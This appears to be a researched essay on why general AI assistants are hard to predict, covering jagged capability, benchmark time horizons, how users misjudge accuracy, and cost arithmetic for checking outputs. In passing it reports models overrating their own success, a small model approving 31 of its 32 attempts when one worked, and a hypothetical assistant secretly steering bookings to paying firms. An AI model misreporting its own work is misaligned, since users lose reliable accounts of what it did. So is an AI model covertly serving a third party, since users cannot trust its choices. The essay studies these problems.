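Uneven ability has lasted longer. TinyFish (2026), a summary of Stanford's AI Index for that year, reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but read analog clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Such gaps can close quickly. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the best model's score rose from 12% to 66% in about a year, close to the human score of 72%. If a user learned in early 2025 that AI can't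 operate a computer, that belief would soon have been out of date.

Repeated attempts at the same task can also differ. *Beyond accuracy*, a study from July 2026, ran twelve models three times each as tools for automating assessment in medical education. Several were flawless whenever they finished the task but failed completely on at least one run. If such a model finishes two runs out of three, two-thirds of the people who try it once will see a flawless result. The study also cites a re-evaluation of leading models in which, in 83% of cases, a ranking based on one run ordered at least one pair of models differently from the majority of three runs.

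*The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, measures how much of a model's error comes from variation between attempts and how much from consistent mistakes. A model is more "incoherent" when variation accounts for a larger share of its error. In all the leading models the study tested, incoherence increased with the length of their reasoning and actions. Larger models were more incoherent in several settings, but not all. Consistent mistakes are easier for users to learn about, so an assistant's behavior on longer tasks may be harder to predict, even for experienced users.

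Some evidence suggests that users can predict where an assistant will make errors. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, from September 2026, found almost perfect accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with no detectable difference between the two languages tested or between published and unpublished questions. Most of the errors were on questions that required updating probabilities or involved changing scientific knowledge. A specialist who knew this could predict fairly well which answers to check. But models from different companies made the same mistakes on the hardest questions, so a user who took agreement between two assistants as confirmation would have been misled on those questions.

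### What a longer explanation does

A user can also look for signs of error in the answer itself. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For each of 40 questions, 301 participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions came from MMLU, with answers by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and from a trivia collection, with answers by GPT-4o mini.

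With the models' ordinary explanations, people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence did much better:

| Model | AUROC of people's confidence | AUROC of the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.592 | 0.781 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so the model's probabilities contained useful information about its errors, but little of it reached the reader. People were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, perhaps partly because the researchers had included many on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, so a participant who expected its usual accuracy would have been too confident. The selection of questions doesn't explain the low AUROC, which depends only on how well participants' confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones.

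In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations. Each one began by saying that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and was either long, short or just that statement. Median lengths ranged from 64 to 115 words for the long explanations and from 24 to 34 for the short ones. People were more confident after longer explanations, apparently because they treated length as a sign of quality, but they were no better at spotting errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the statement alone, a difference too small to matter.

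Users also took the models' expressions of doubt seriously, which suggests that they could judge answers better if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the two happened to match, so that "I am not sure" appeared when the model gave its answer a low probability. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This remedy depends on a good internal measure of confidence, which post-training often makes worse.

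Even then, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They had no special knowledge of the subjects and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user can find a better one or leave the question open.

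### Consultants on both sides of the frontier

The best-known test of whether experts make better predictions in their own field is an experiment with management consultants, which Harvard Business School released as a working paper in September 2023. It popularized the phrase "jagged technological frontier" for the uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do. TinyFish attributes the paper to Dell'Acqua and colleagues. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) notes that *Organization Science* published it in March 2026.

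The researchers compared highly trained consultants with and without access to GPT-4. On tasks the model could handle, those with access completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster on average and produced significantly better solutions. On one complex managerial task, which the researchers had chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants with access were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it.

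The consultants would have done better on this task, on average, if they had ignored GPT-4. Dreyfuss and Raux interpret the loss as a failure to judge whether GPT-4 could do the task well. They also cite work on radiologists, whose diagnoses didn't become more accurate with high-quality AI predictions, because they gave those predictions the wrong weight.

The experiment shows that professional skill isn't enough to recognize which tasks the model can do, particularly when the same tool has just been helpful on similar work. But the size of the consultants' loss can't be applied to today's work. It comes from one task, which the researchers selected because GPT-4 failed it, and current models may well be able to do it. The experiment also doesn't establish how often such tasks come up in a consultant's ordinary week, or whether the gains outweigh the losses.

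### Does experience correct users?

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this directly. Over 60 rounds, 117 participants gave mathematics problems to either a person or an AI, found out whether their choice had succeeded and earned a small bonus if it had. Half the problems were easy for people and half were hard, and colors marked the two types. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each type. At the end, participants chose who would do ten more problems of each type.

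The best choice was to use people for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones, which would solve 14.4 of the 20 problems on average. Using AI for everything would solve 13.2. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants made the best choice and 34% used AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box", 73% made the best choice and 15% used AI for everything.

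Most people learned the pattern, and they learned it better when the AI seemed less human. Some of those who didn't learn it may have been misled by chance. The AI was 12 points worse than the person on the easy problems, but a participant who tried each of them 15 times on those problems would still see the AI do at least as well about 30% of the time. This was equally likely with both presentations, so it can't explain the difference between them.

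*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), an earlier study with less encouraging results, found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Their picture of the AI's strengths and weaknesses remained incomplete. In WildChat, users repeated some misconceptions in later conversations but not others.

Outside an experiment, learning is harder because nobody marks the answers. A user learns only from the mistakes they notice. If an assistant is right with probability a, and the user notices a share d of its mistakes, its accuracy will appear to be

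1 − (1 − a) · d

An assistant that is right 80% of the time will seem to be right 95% of the time to a user who catches a quarter of its errors. With more use, the user becomes more certain of the 95% figure, but it doesn't get closer to 80%. The change from evasive answers to plausible wrong ones therefore makes the assistant's reliability harder for users to learn, because everyone notices a refusal but users can miss a plausible error.

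Users also misjudge how well they perform with an assistant. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that people did better on a test with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. AI literacy didn't help, and Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggested that it may be too technical to be useful in practice. According to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, strong and weak performers overestimated their scores by similar amounts. The AI alone also scored higher on average than people using it, because they sometimes accepted its mistakes and sometimes overruled it when it was right.

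How much users learn from experience therefore depends largely on the feedback they get. A programmer who runs the assistant's code quickly discovers many of its errors, though not a hidden security hole. Someone who asks for pension advice may wait twenty years to find out whether it was good, and the company will have replaced the model many times by then.

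## Comparing a general assistant with one built for a single task

A restaurant's booking system sometimes gets the day wrong, and after a few months the owner knows roughly how often. Few people get to know a general assistant that well. The argument that it is harder to predict than a system built for one task goes like this:

1. A narrow assistant meets the same kinds of input in use as in testing, so its measured error rate carries over.
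2. A general assistant meets an open range of tasks.
3. It is much better at some of these tasks than at others.
4. Its answers are equally fluent whether it is good at a task or not.
5. Its failures are therefore harder to foresee.

The conclusion holds for most uses, but every premise needs some qualification.

### When an error rate carries over

Take an invented assistant that gets 0.5% of type A tasks wrong and 15% of type B tasks. Its overall error rate depends on how often each type comes up:

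overall error = m_A · e_A + m_B · e_B

Here m is a type's share of the tasks and e is the error rate on that type.

| Share of type A | Share of type B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.45% + 1.50% = 1.95% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25% + 7.50% = 7.75% |
| 0% | 100% | 15% |

A developer who tests the assistant on a mix of 90% type A and 10% type B will report an error rate of 1.95%. A company whose staff ask for both types equally often will see 7.75%, about four times as many errors from the same system. The increase is the change in B's share times the difference between the two types' error rates, or 0.4 × 14.5 = 5.8 percentage points.

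The measured error rate carries over to deployment if the mix of tasks hardly changes or if the assistant is about equally reliable on every task. A booking system usually meets the first condition. An assistant that got 2% of every kind of task wrong would meet the second, whatever mix of tasks people gave it. A general assistant typically meets neither condition.

An open range also makes testing less complete. If one in a thousand of the developer's test requests is type B, a test of 1,000 requests will include about one. Whether the assistant gets it right or wrong, the developer learns almost nothing about the 15%.

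But one person often uses the assistant for a much narrower range of tasks than its users do as a whole. Someone who only asks it to turn meeting notes into minutes makes fairly similar requests over time, so they could measure an error rate that applies to their own work.

### How uneven current assistants are

OpenAI's coding agents perform unevenly across tasks that an outsider could easily take for the same kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the agents perform in the company's own AI research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that without help they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

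Differences between fields can be larger still. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor perception. Models have since improved at computer use, so the ratio is probably out of date.

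Models also do worse at work that a program can't check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A system can be uneven and still predictable. Everyone knows that a pocket calculator can do arithmetic but can't write poetry. A general assistant is harder to predict because its answers don't show where its abilities end, which is why readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

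Like a general assistant's, a booking system's wrong answers read as well as its correct ones. It may write "Your table is booked for Thursday" when the customer asked for Tuesday. But the customer knows which day they asked for and can easily spot the mistake, whereas someone who asks about a tax rule usually does so because they don't know it. The lack of any sign of error therefore matters most when the user has no other way to check the answer.

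### A bridge with uneven spans

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains mathematically how an assistant can do well on average and still fail its users unexpectedly. In the model, all tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number. The answers follow a random path called Brownian motion, so neighboring tasks tend to have similar answers, but even a small step along the line can change the answer noticeably.

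The AI has the right answer at certain places on the line, called knowledge points, which lie at random distances from each other. For a task x between two knowledge points a and b, it draws a straight line between the two known answers and reads off a value. Its expected squared error is

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

This is zero at either knowledge point and largest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. Its average over the gap is one-sixth of the length. Longer gaps therefore produce worse answers, and the user can't see where the gaps are.

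Gans compares the knowledge points to pylons under a bridge. Suppose the spans between pylons alternate between 2 meters and 8 meters. An engineer who measures each span once gets an average of 5 meters. But a person crossing the bridge spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average length of the span underfoot is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters

This is known as the inspection paradox. Someone who can tolerate an average span of 6 meters would cross if they trusted the engineer's figure, but would be right to refuse. A benchmark with one question per topic, regardless of the topic's size, has the same flaw as the engineer's figure.

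The effect is stronger when the gaps are random. If there are λ knowledge points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. The expected error is 1/(3λ), twice the expected error in a gap of average length.

Now double the density of pylons, so that every span is half as long. The spans are 1 and 4 meters, the engineer's average falls from 5 to 2.5 and the walker's from 6.8 to 3.4. The bridge is twice as good by either measure, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans. In general,

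experienced gap = average gap × (1 + CV²)

where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. For the bridge, CV is 3/5 and the multiplier is 1.36. Halving every gap halves both the standard deviation and the mean, so CV doesn't change. For random gaps CV is always 1, however dense the knowledge points are.

Gans argues that developers can do better by filling the largest gaps. Adding one pylon in the middle of each 8-meter span would leave spans of 2, 4 and 4 meters, and the walker's average would be 3.6 meters. That is nearly as good as doubling the density, with half as many new pylons.

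The remaining unevenness is relative, however, and bad answers become much rarer. Suppose a user has a fixed tolerance for error and only just breaks even by relying on every answer. Gans's formulas then imply that nearly 40% of tasks have an expected error above that tolerance. Doubling the density reduces this share to about 12%, and doubling it again reduces it to about 1%.

A user who could see the pylons would do well much sooner, by using the AI only near them. At the break-even point, this user would gain about a third of what perfect answers would be worth, while a user who can't see the pylons gains nothing on average. Gans therefore treats jagged capability mainly as an information problem.

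### What the model assumes

Gans models tasks as points on a line and answers as numbers scored by squared error, because these choices give exact formulas. Most real answers can't be scored this way. Real tasks also vary in many ways at once, but the inspection paradox still applies when they do.

Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that scaling adds knowledge points in the same random pattern as before. The lasting unevenness follows directly from this assumption, so Gans's model explains it only to the extent that training works this way. Gans acknowledges that coverage in practice differs between regions, which could make some regions hard even for very large models.

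The other assumption is that users' tasks fall evenly along the line. This is doubtful, because people presumably write most about what others most often ask about. Training data would then be densest where requests are most common, so ordinary users would meet fewer long gaps than the model predicts, and people with unusual tasks would meet more.

An assistant built for a single task has to handle only a narrow range of situations, so its developer can check its behavior across the whole range and add training examples wherever the gaps between existing ones look too wide.

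### Where the gaps come from

Gans takes the gaps as given. Tsiokos (October 2026) looked for their causes in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* by training networks small enough to examine in detail. Each round of an artificial game shows the network a board with four weights placed in five slots. Only the total weight in the first slot matters. A low total turns a hidden switch off, a high total turns it on, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The network has to predict whether the next board's total will be low, middling or high. The probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25% when the switch is off, and 25%, 25% and 50% when it is on. To predict well, the network needs to judge the total and remember whether the switch is on.

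Three networks trained only to predict were very accurate by the usual measure. Their average divergence from the true odds was at most 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 for a predictor that reads the board perfectly but has no memory. Tsiokos then tested them on specially constructed sequences of boards. In the worst cases, each network's prediction was about 0.25 from the true odds in total variation distance, which is the size of error that having the switch in the wrong position would produce.

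Tsiokos also tested three similar networks on all 24,435 possible boards. The first misread 58 boards, the second 328 and the third 87. Of these 473 misreadings, 433 involved totals close to the cutoffs between low, middling and high, although only about 4% of boards have such totals.

One might blame a lack of training examples near the cutoffs, but adding more didn't reliably fix the problem. Other changes had large effects even though the training examples stayed the same:

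- When Tsiokos trained networks to work out the totals as well, connecting those results to the part that makes the prediction cut the misreadings by a factor of between 1.3 and 17.
- Networks given the exact totals misread 0, 0 and 2 boards when each possible total had its own input, but 317, 121 and 10 when the total arrived as an ordinary number.
- Three networks that computed every total correctly lost much of this ability after a single further training step aimed only at prediction. They were then right in 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test cases.

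Missing data therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least in this game. A network can have the information it needs and fail to use it, or lose it while learning something else. But these networks had about 40,000 parameters, Tsiokos trained only three for each condition, and some failures remained unexplained, so it is unclear how much of this applies to large language models.

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, put more weight on missing data. They argue that text records what people did but seldom how they noticed a mistake or decided to try something else, so models learn these skills poorly. For example, leading models from late 2025 had to build a web page for practicing three chess endgames, each with a checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces, but the positions they set up were often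 impossible. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. The program had loaded a chess library that could have caught this error. A novice programmer might have struggled with the movable pieces but would probably have checked the puzzles.

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) attributes jagged, or uneven, capability to training that puts much more pressure on some abilities than on others. Consistent with this, the research group Epoch AI found faster improvement on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning easy.

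These explanations are compatible, and they make the unevenness partly predictable. A user can reasonably expect an assistant to be stronger at mathematics than at choosing a research direction. But that rule is too coarse to predict how an assistant will do on individual tasks. OpenAI's agents failed most of the complex inference tasks even though programming is one of the areas developers train hardest.

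### Narrow systems that learn shortcuts

Narrow systems can also fail badly after doing very well on tests. A common cause is shortcut learning, in which a system learns to rely on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data.

Suppose a hospital trains a program to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. One patient in five has pneumonia. The hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for 80% of these patients, because they are too ill to move, and for 10% of the others. A program that recognizes only the portable machine's images, and says "pneumonia" whenever it sees one, will be right 88% of the time:

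0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.88

If a clinic with the same share of pneumonia patients uses portable machines for everyone, the program will diagnose pneumonia in every patient and be right 20% of the time. These numbers are invented, but something similar happened when Laubrock trained OLMo 2 to recognize AI-written news articles. The model then did worse than chance on chat messages.

The networks in Tsiokos's game are another example, since it would be hard to design a narrower task. A measured error rate therefore applies only while the inputs resemble the test inputs, and having one task doesn't guarantee that they will.

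Failures are more likely to be found in advance when the task is narrow. Tsiokos could test every board, and although the hospital can't test every possible X-ray, it can list the things likely to vary, such as the machine, the patient's age and the position of the body, and test each of them. Nobody can make such a list for a general assistant. The hospital can also notice when the clinic buys a different machine.

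### Steadier than a base model

Post-training makes models more predictable in many ways, which could be an argument for general assistants. Sorensen and colleagues found greater predictability when they counted valid answers to plain requests. The persona selection model also suggests that an assistant will have a consistent character.

An assistant can be more predictable than its base model but still much less predictable than a booking system. Post-training can even make failures harder to notice. A base model has obviously failed if it continues a request with another request, while an assistant that can't do a task may still produce something that looks like a proper answer.

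### The customer-service bot

When a phone company's customer-service bot runs on a general language model, it is narrow mostly because it has been instructed to discuss nothing but phone contracts. Customers can still type anything, and the model can still write anything in reply. An old frame-based system has no slot for a question such as whether a cancellation fee is legal, but the bot may well answer it with a confident paragraph about contract law.

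The bot does share one advantage with a narrow system. The company can estimate the bot's average error rate from past conversations, because customers probably ask mostly about bills, coverage and broken phones, in similar proportions each month. The company knows much less about how bad the worst answer could be, and replacing the model behind the bot could change both the error rate and the worst answer.

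To make the bot properly narrow, the company would have to restrict what the bot can output. The model could, for example, translate each message into a few permitted values, such as "billing" and "March", while ordinary software looks up the account and fills in a prewritten reply. The model could still choose the wrong month, but it couldn't invent a law. However, the company could no longer help customers whose problems don't fit those values, and helping them was probably a reason for using a general model.

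### Whether failures will become too rare to matter

The most serious objection is that models are improving so fast that their failures may soon be too rare to worry about. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the best public models have 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. They estimate that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months.

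However, succeeding half the time is a low standard. GPT-5's 80% horizon in 2025 was only 25 minutes, about 18% of its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, citing METR's report).

If a model had the same small chance of failing at each step, the ratio would be higher. With a 99% chance of success per step, a model would finish a 69-step task about half the time and a 22-step task about 80% of the time, for a ratio of 0.32. Mineault and colleagues found ratios close to that for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but about 0.2 for leading models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos in 2026. Over that period the 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours. The models got much better at tasks of every length, but the length they could complete 80% of the time stayed at about a fifth of the length they could complete half the time.

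Mineault and colleagues see the fall from 0.3 to 0.2 as progress, because a model's success rate then declines more slowly as tasks get longer. People have an even lower ratio, 0.04, so a large gap between the two horizons doesn't indicate a weakness specific to AI. The gap still makes the 50% figure a poor guide to what a user can depend on.

METR fits its results with a curve that can be written as

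P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / t₅₀)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person and t₅₀ is the 50% horizon. A ratio of 0.2 corresponds to b ≈ 0.86. If the curve kept this shape, the growth from one hour to 27 would have the following effect:

| Time the task takes a person | Failures with a 1-hour horizon | Failures with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 18% | 1% |
| 2 hours | 64% | 10% |
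| 8 hours | 86% | 26% |
| 27 hours | 94% | 50% |

These rough figures partly support the objection. Failures on short tasks of this kind are becoming rare, and someone who keeps giving an assistant the same ten-minute jobs has much less to worry about than in early 2025. But people tend to give a better assistant harder work. Someone who moves from ten-minute jobs to eight-hour jobs as the horizon grows would see the failure rate rise from 18% to 26%.

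For some uses, even a 1% failure rate is too high. For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the same curve gives a 99% horizon of only about 8 minutes, but nobody has checked this estimate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR, which published it, expects horizons at high reliability to grow in a similar way to the others.

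The same page describes a test in which METR ran GPT-5 several times on each of a set of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is around the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew only a task's length could predict the results little better than chance, but knowing which group each task belonged to would let them predict two-thirds of the results with near certainty. Most of the apparent randomness came from not knowing where GPT-5 was strong, as in Gans's model.

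Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of handling uncertainty in the human times hardly changed the doubling time, but that a plausible systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

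Results on ordinary work may be considerably worse than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR's agents did worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on real work inside OpenAI and Google with what benchmark scores would suggest for the same models. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The true gap could be much smaller, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a broader index of scores and, as an objection he discusses points out, some of the real tasks may have been impossible. But even if the gap were only five or ten times, a company couldn't apply a benchmark horizon to its own projects.

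## Deciding how far to rely on an assistant

Benchmark scores predict performance on ordinary work so poorly that people mostly have to find out for themselves how far they can rely on an assistant. For a routine task, they can estimate how often the assistant is right using a few hundred real cases and simple arithmetic, though accuracy may not be their only concern.

### Reliance and trust

Reliance is acting on a system's output, with or without checking it first. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, distinguish reliance from trust. When we merely rely on someone, we predict what they will do from what they have done before, whatever their motives. Trusting someone also means expecting them to mean well or keep a commitment, and they can betray us.

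Manzini and colleagues think the concept of trust applies to AI assistants, partly because AI systems are too opaque and irregular to predict from past performance alone, and partly because users also depend on the people who build them. Some philosophers conclude instead that nobody can really trust a machine, because it has no motives. Manzini and colleagues look for competence and alignment in both the assistant and its developer. Competence is the ability to do what the user expects, and alignment is acting in line with the user's values and interests.

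An assistant can be competent without being aligned. In one of their examples, a user trusts an assistant like a friend to book holidays that suit them, but the developer designed it to favor airlines and hotels that pay to be favored. Every booking might have the right dates and destination, so a test that counts mistakes would find none. The user could compare prices, but only the company knows why the assistant chose that hotel. Users can measure competence themselves, but most of the evidence about alignment has to come from the developer or from someone with the power to inspect it.

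### Five steps

A user or company can decide about competence one task at a time:

1. Name the task and the configuration. "Working with contracts" is too broad to test. "Finding the renewal date in a supplier's contract, with this version of the model, these instructions and these tools" is narrow enough.
2. Estimate what a right answer saves, what an unnoticed error costs and what a check costs.
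3. Test the assistant on real cases, with the people who will use it.
4. Choose between unchecked use, checked use and no use.
5. Test again whenever the model, the instructions, the tools or the kind of work changes.

For the contracts, suppose that a right answer saves 10 minutes. An error that nobody notices costs 200 minutes, because someone has to deal with a contract that renewed by accident. A check takes 3 minutes and catches every error. If a is the assistant's accuracy, the average gain per contract, compared with reading it by hand, is

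unchecked use: 10a − 200(1 − a)

checked use: 10a − 3

When a check finds an error, the person reads the contract themselves, so they save nothing and lose only the 3 minutes.

| Accuracy | Gain from unchecked use | Gain from checked use |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −147.5 minutes | −0.5 minutes |
| 90% | −11 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 96% | 1.6 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| 98.5% | 6.85 minutes | 6.85 minutes |
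| 99.5% | 8.95 minutes | 6.95 minutes |

Using the assistant without checking its answers saves time on average only when its accuracy is above 200/210, or 95.2%. Checking saves even more time until accuracy reaches 98.5%. A check takes 3 minutes and prevents an average loss of 200(1 − a) minutes, where a is the accuracy, so it is worth doing while the error rate is above 3/200. At 96% accuracy, for example, a user saves about four times as much time by checking. Below 30%, using the assistant wastes time even with checking.

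At a given accuracy, whether checking is worthwhile depends only on the time a check takes and the time an error wastes, not on the 10 minutes a right answer saves. If the assistant were drafting text that someone would rewrite anyway, an error might waste only 20 minutes, and using the draft unchecked would be the best choice at 85% accuracy or higher.

### How many cases to test

Suppose the company tests the assistant on 200 contracts and finds no errors. If the true error rate were e, the chance of this would be (1 − e)²⁰⁰, which is 5% when e is 1.49%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1.5%. For n cases without an error, the 95% upper limit is approximately 3/n.

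This result only just justifies unchecked use. A single error in the 200 contracts would raise the limit to 2.35%, and the company should then keep checking. A good assistant can easily fail such a test, because one with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 37% chance of getting all 200 contracts right.

The test adds almost no work, because checked use is worthwhile anyway and the company only has to record what the checks find. At 99.5% accuracy, it would save about 23 hours over the 200 contracts while still checking every one. It also has little reason to rush to stop checking, since dropping a check saves at most the 3 minutes the check takes.

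### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

Real checks miss errors. If a check catches a share d of them, the gain from checked use becomes

10a − 200(1 − a)(1 − d) − 3

If an assistant is 90% accurate, using it saves 6 minutes when the check catches every error, saves nothing when the check catches 70% of errors, and loses 4 minutes when the check catches half. Imperfect checks also weaken the test, because the tester counts every missed error as a right answer. If the checks catch 70% of errors, a test of 200 cases that finds no errors only puts the error rate below about 2.1%.

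Having another model check the work doesn't solve this. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave models 32 attempts at each command-line task and had them pick the one most likely to have succeeded. Picking at random would have been right 42% of the time, and picking a successful attempt whenever there was one would have been right 85% of the time. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, was right 64.6% of the time, and two models with 9 billion parameters were right about 55% of the time. On one task, a small model approved 31 of its own 32 attempts, although only one had worked.

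The test cases may also be unrepresentative. People trying out a new tool tend to choose clean, typical examples, and the mix of tasks can change later. The safest approach is to test cases in the order they arrive, including the badly scanned ones.

Errors can also cluster. Suppose the 200 contracts come from 20 suppliers, each with its own standard form, and the assistant reads a given form either always correctly or always wrongly. The company has then in effect tested 20 cases, and a perfect result only puts the error rate below 14%.

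Finally, an average loss of 200 minutes may not reflect a rare but disastrous error. If one error in a thousand would lose the company its biggest customer, a test of 200 cases will probably not include such an error. The company should keep checking the contracts where one could occur, however well the test went.

### Asking the assistant whether it will succeed

A test gives one error rate for the whole task, but a user would rather know which answers to check. To find out, the user could ask the assistant how likely it is to succeed on each one.

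*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how well models could predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, although the Claude models improved as they became more capable.

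The researchers then offered each model a series of nine jobs that paid $1 for success and carried a $1 penalty for failure. Each model could do about half of the jobs, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior after failures and kept earning about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the jobs, and its profits rose, mostly because it became more cautious. It did not get better at picking out the jobs it could do. The models' decisions made sense given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

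The same problem occurs on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents attempt 100 difficult changes to real software. Another agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reviewing the result.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after review | AUROC before the work | AUROC after review |
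|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished work made none of the models better at recognizing failures, perhaps because the solutions looked plausible. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but they are the same for all three models. Asking several models doesn't help much either. Before the work began, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

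Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the solution was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more on failed solutions than on successful ones, so the reviews probably became more informative. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell by about the same amount on both. A user could correct that model's estimates just as well by recording how often the solutions it rates at 70% succeed, but the corrected estimates would still be little help in deciding which solutions to reject.

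Newer models are still overconfident. Suvarna and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of command-line tasks and 15 on another, while two smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and one of the smaller models both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and the smaller model in none.

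These forecasts therefore can't replace a measured error rate. They can help a user decide which answers to check first, if the user has seen that answers with low estimates are wrong more often on that task.

### What a useful expression of doubt is worth

An assistant can also express doubt in its answers without being asked. Users take such doubt seriously, so whether it saves or wastes effort depends on whether it is justified.

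Suppose the contract assistant is right 97% of the time and marks 10% of its answers as doubtful, and those answers contain 80% of its errors. The company saves 8.2 minutes per contract if it checks only the doubtful answers, 6.7 if it checks every answer, and 3.7 if it checks none. If the assistant placed the marks at random, checking only the marked answers would save 4 minutes. The usefulness of the marks therefore depends on how many of the errors they cover, which the company can count during its test.

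### Matching a task to a model's abilities

None of this helps much with a new kind of task, for which the user has no record. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, propose comparing a task's demands with a model's abilities. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and how unusual a question is. GPT-4o then used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, with levels from 0 to 5 or more. A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right.

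One DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical grade-school mathematics problem requires level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, and the model solved 90.5% of such problems. A set of hard olympiad problems requires levels of around 4 or 5, and the model solved 13.3% of them. Both sets are meant to test mathematical reasoning, so a user who knew only the first score would have expected a much higher second score.

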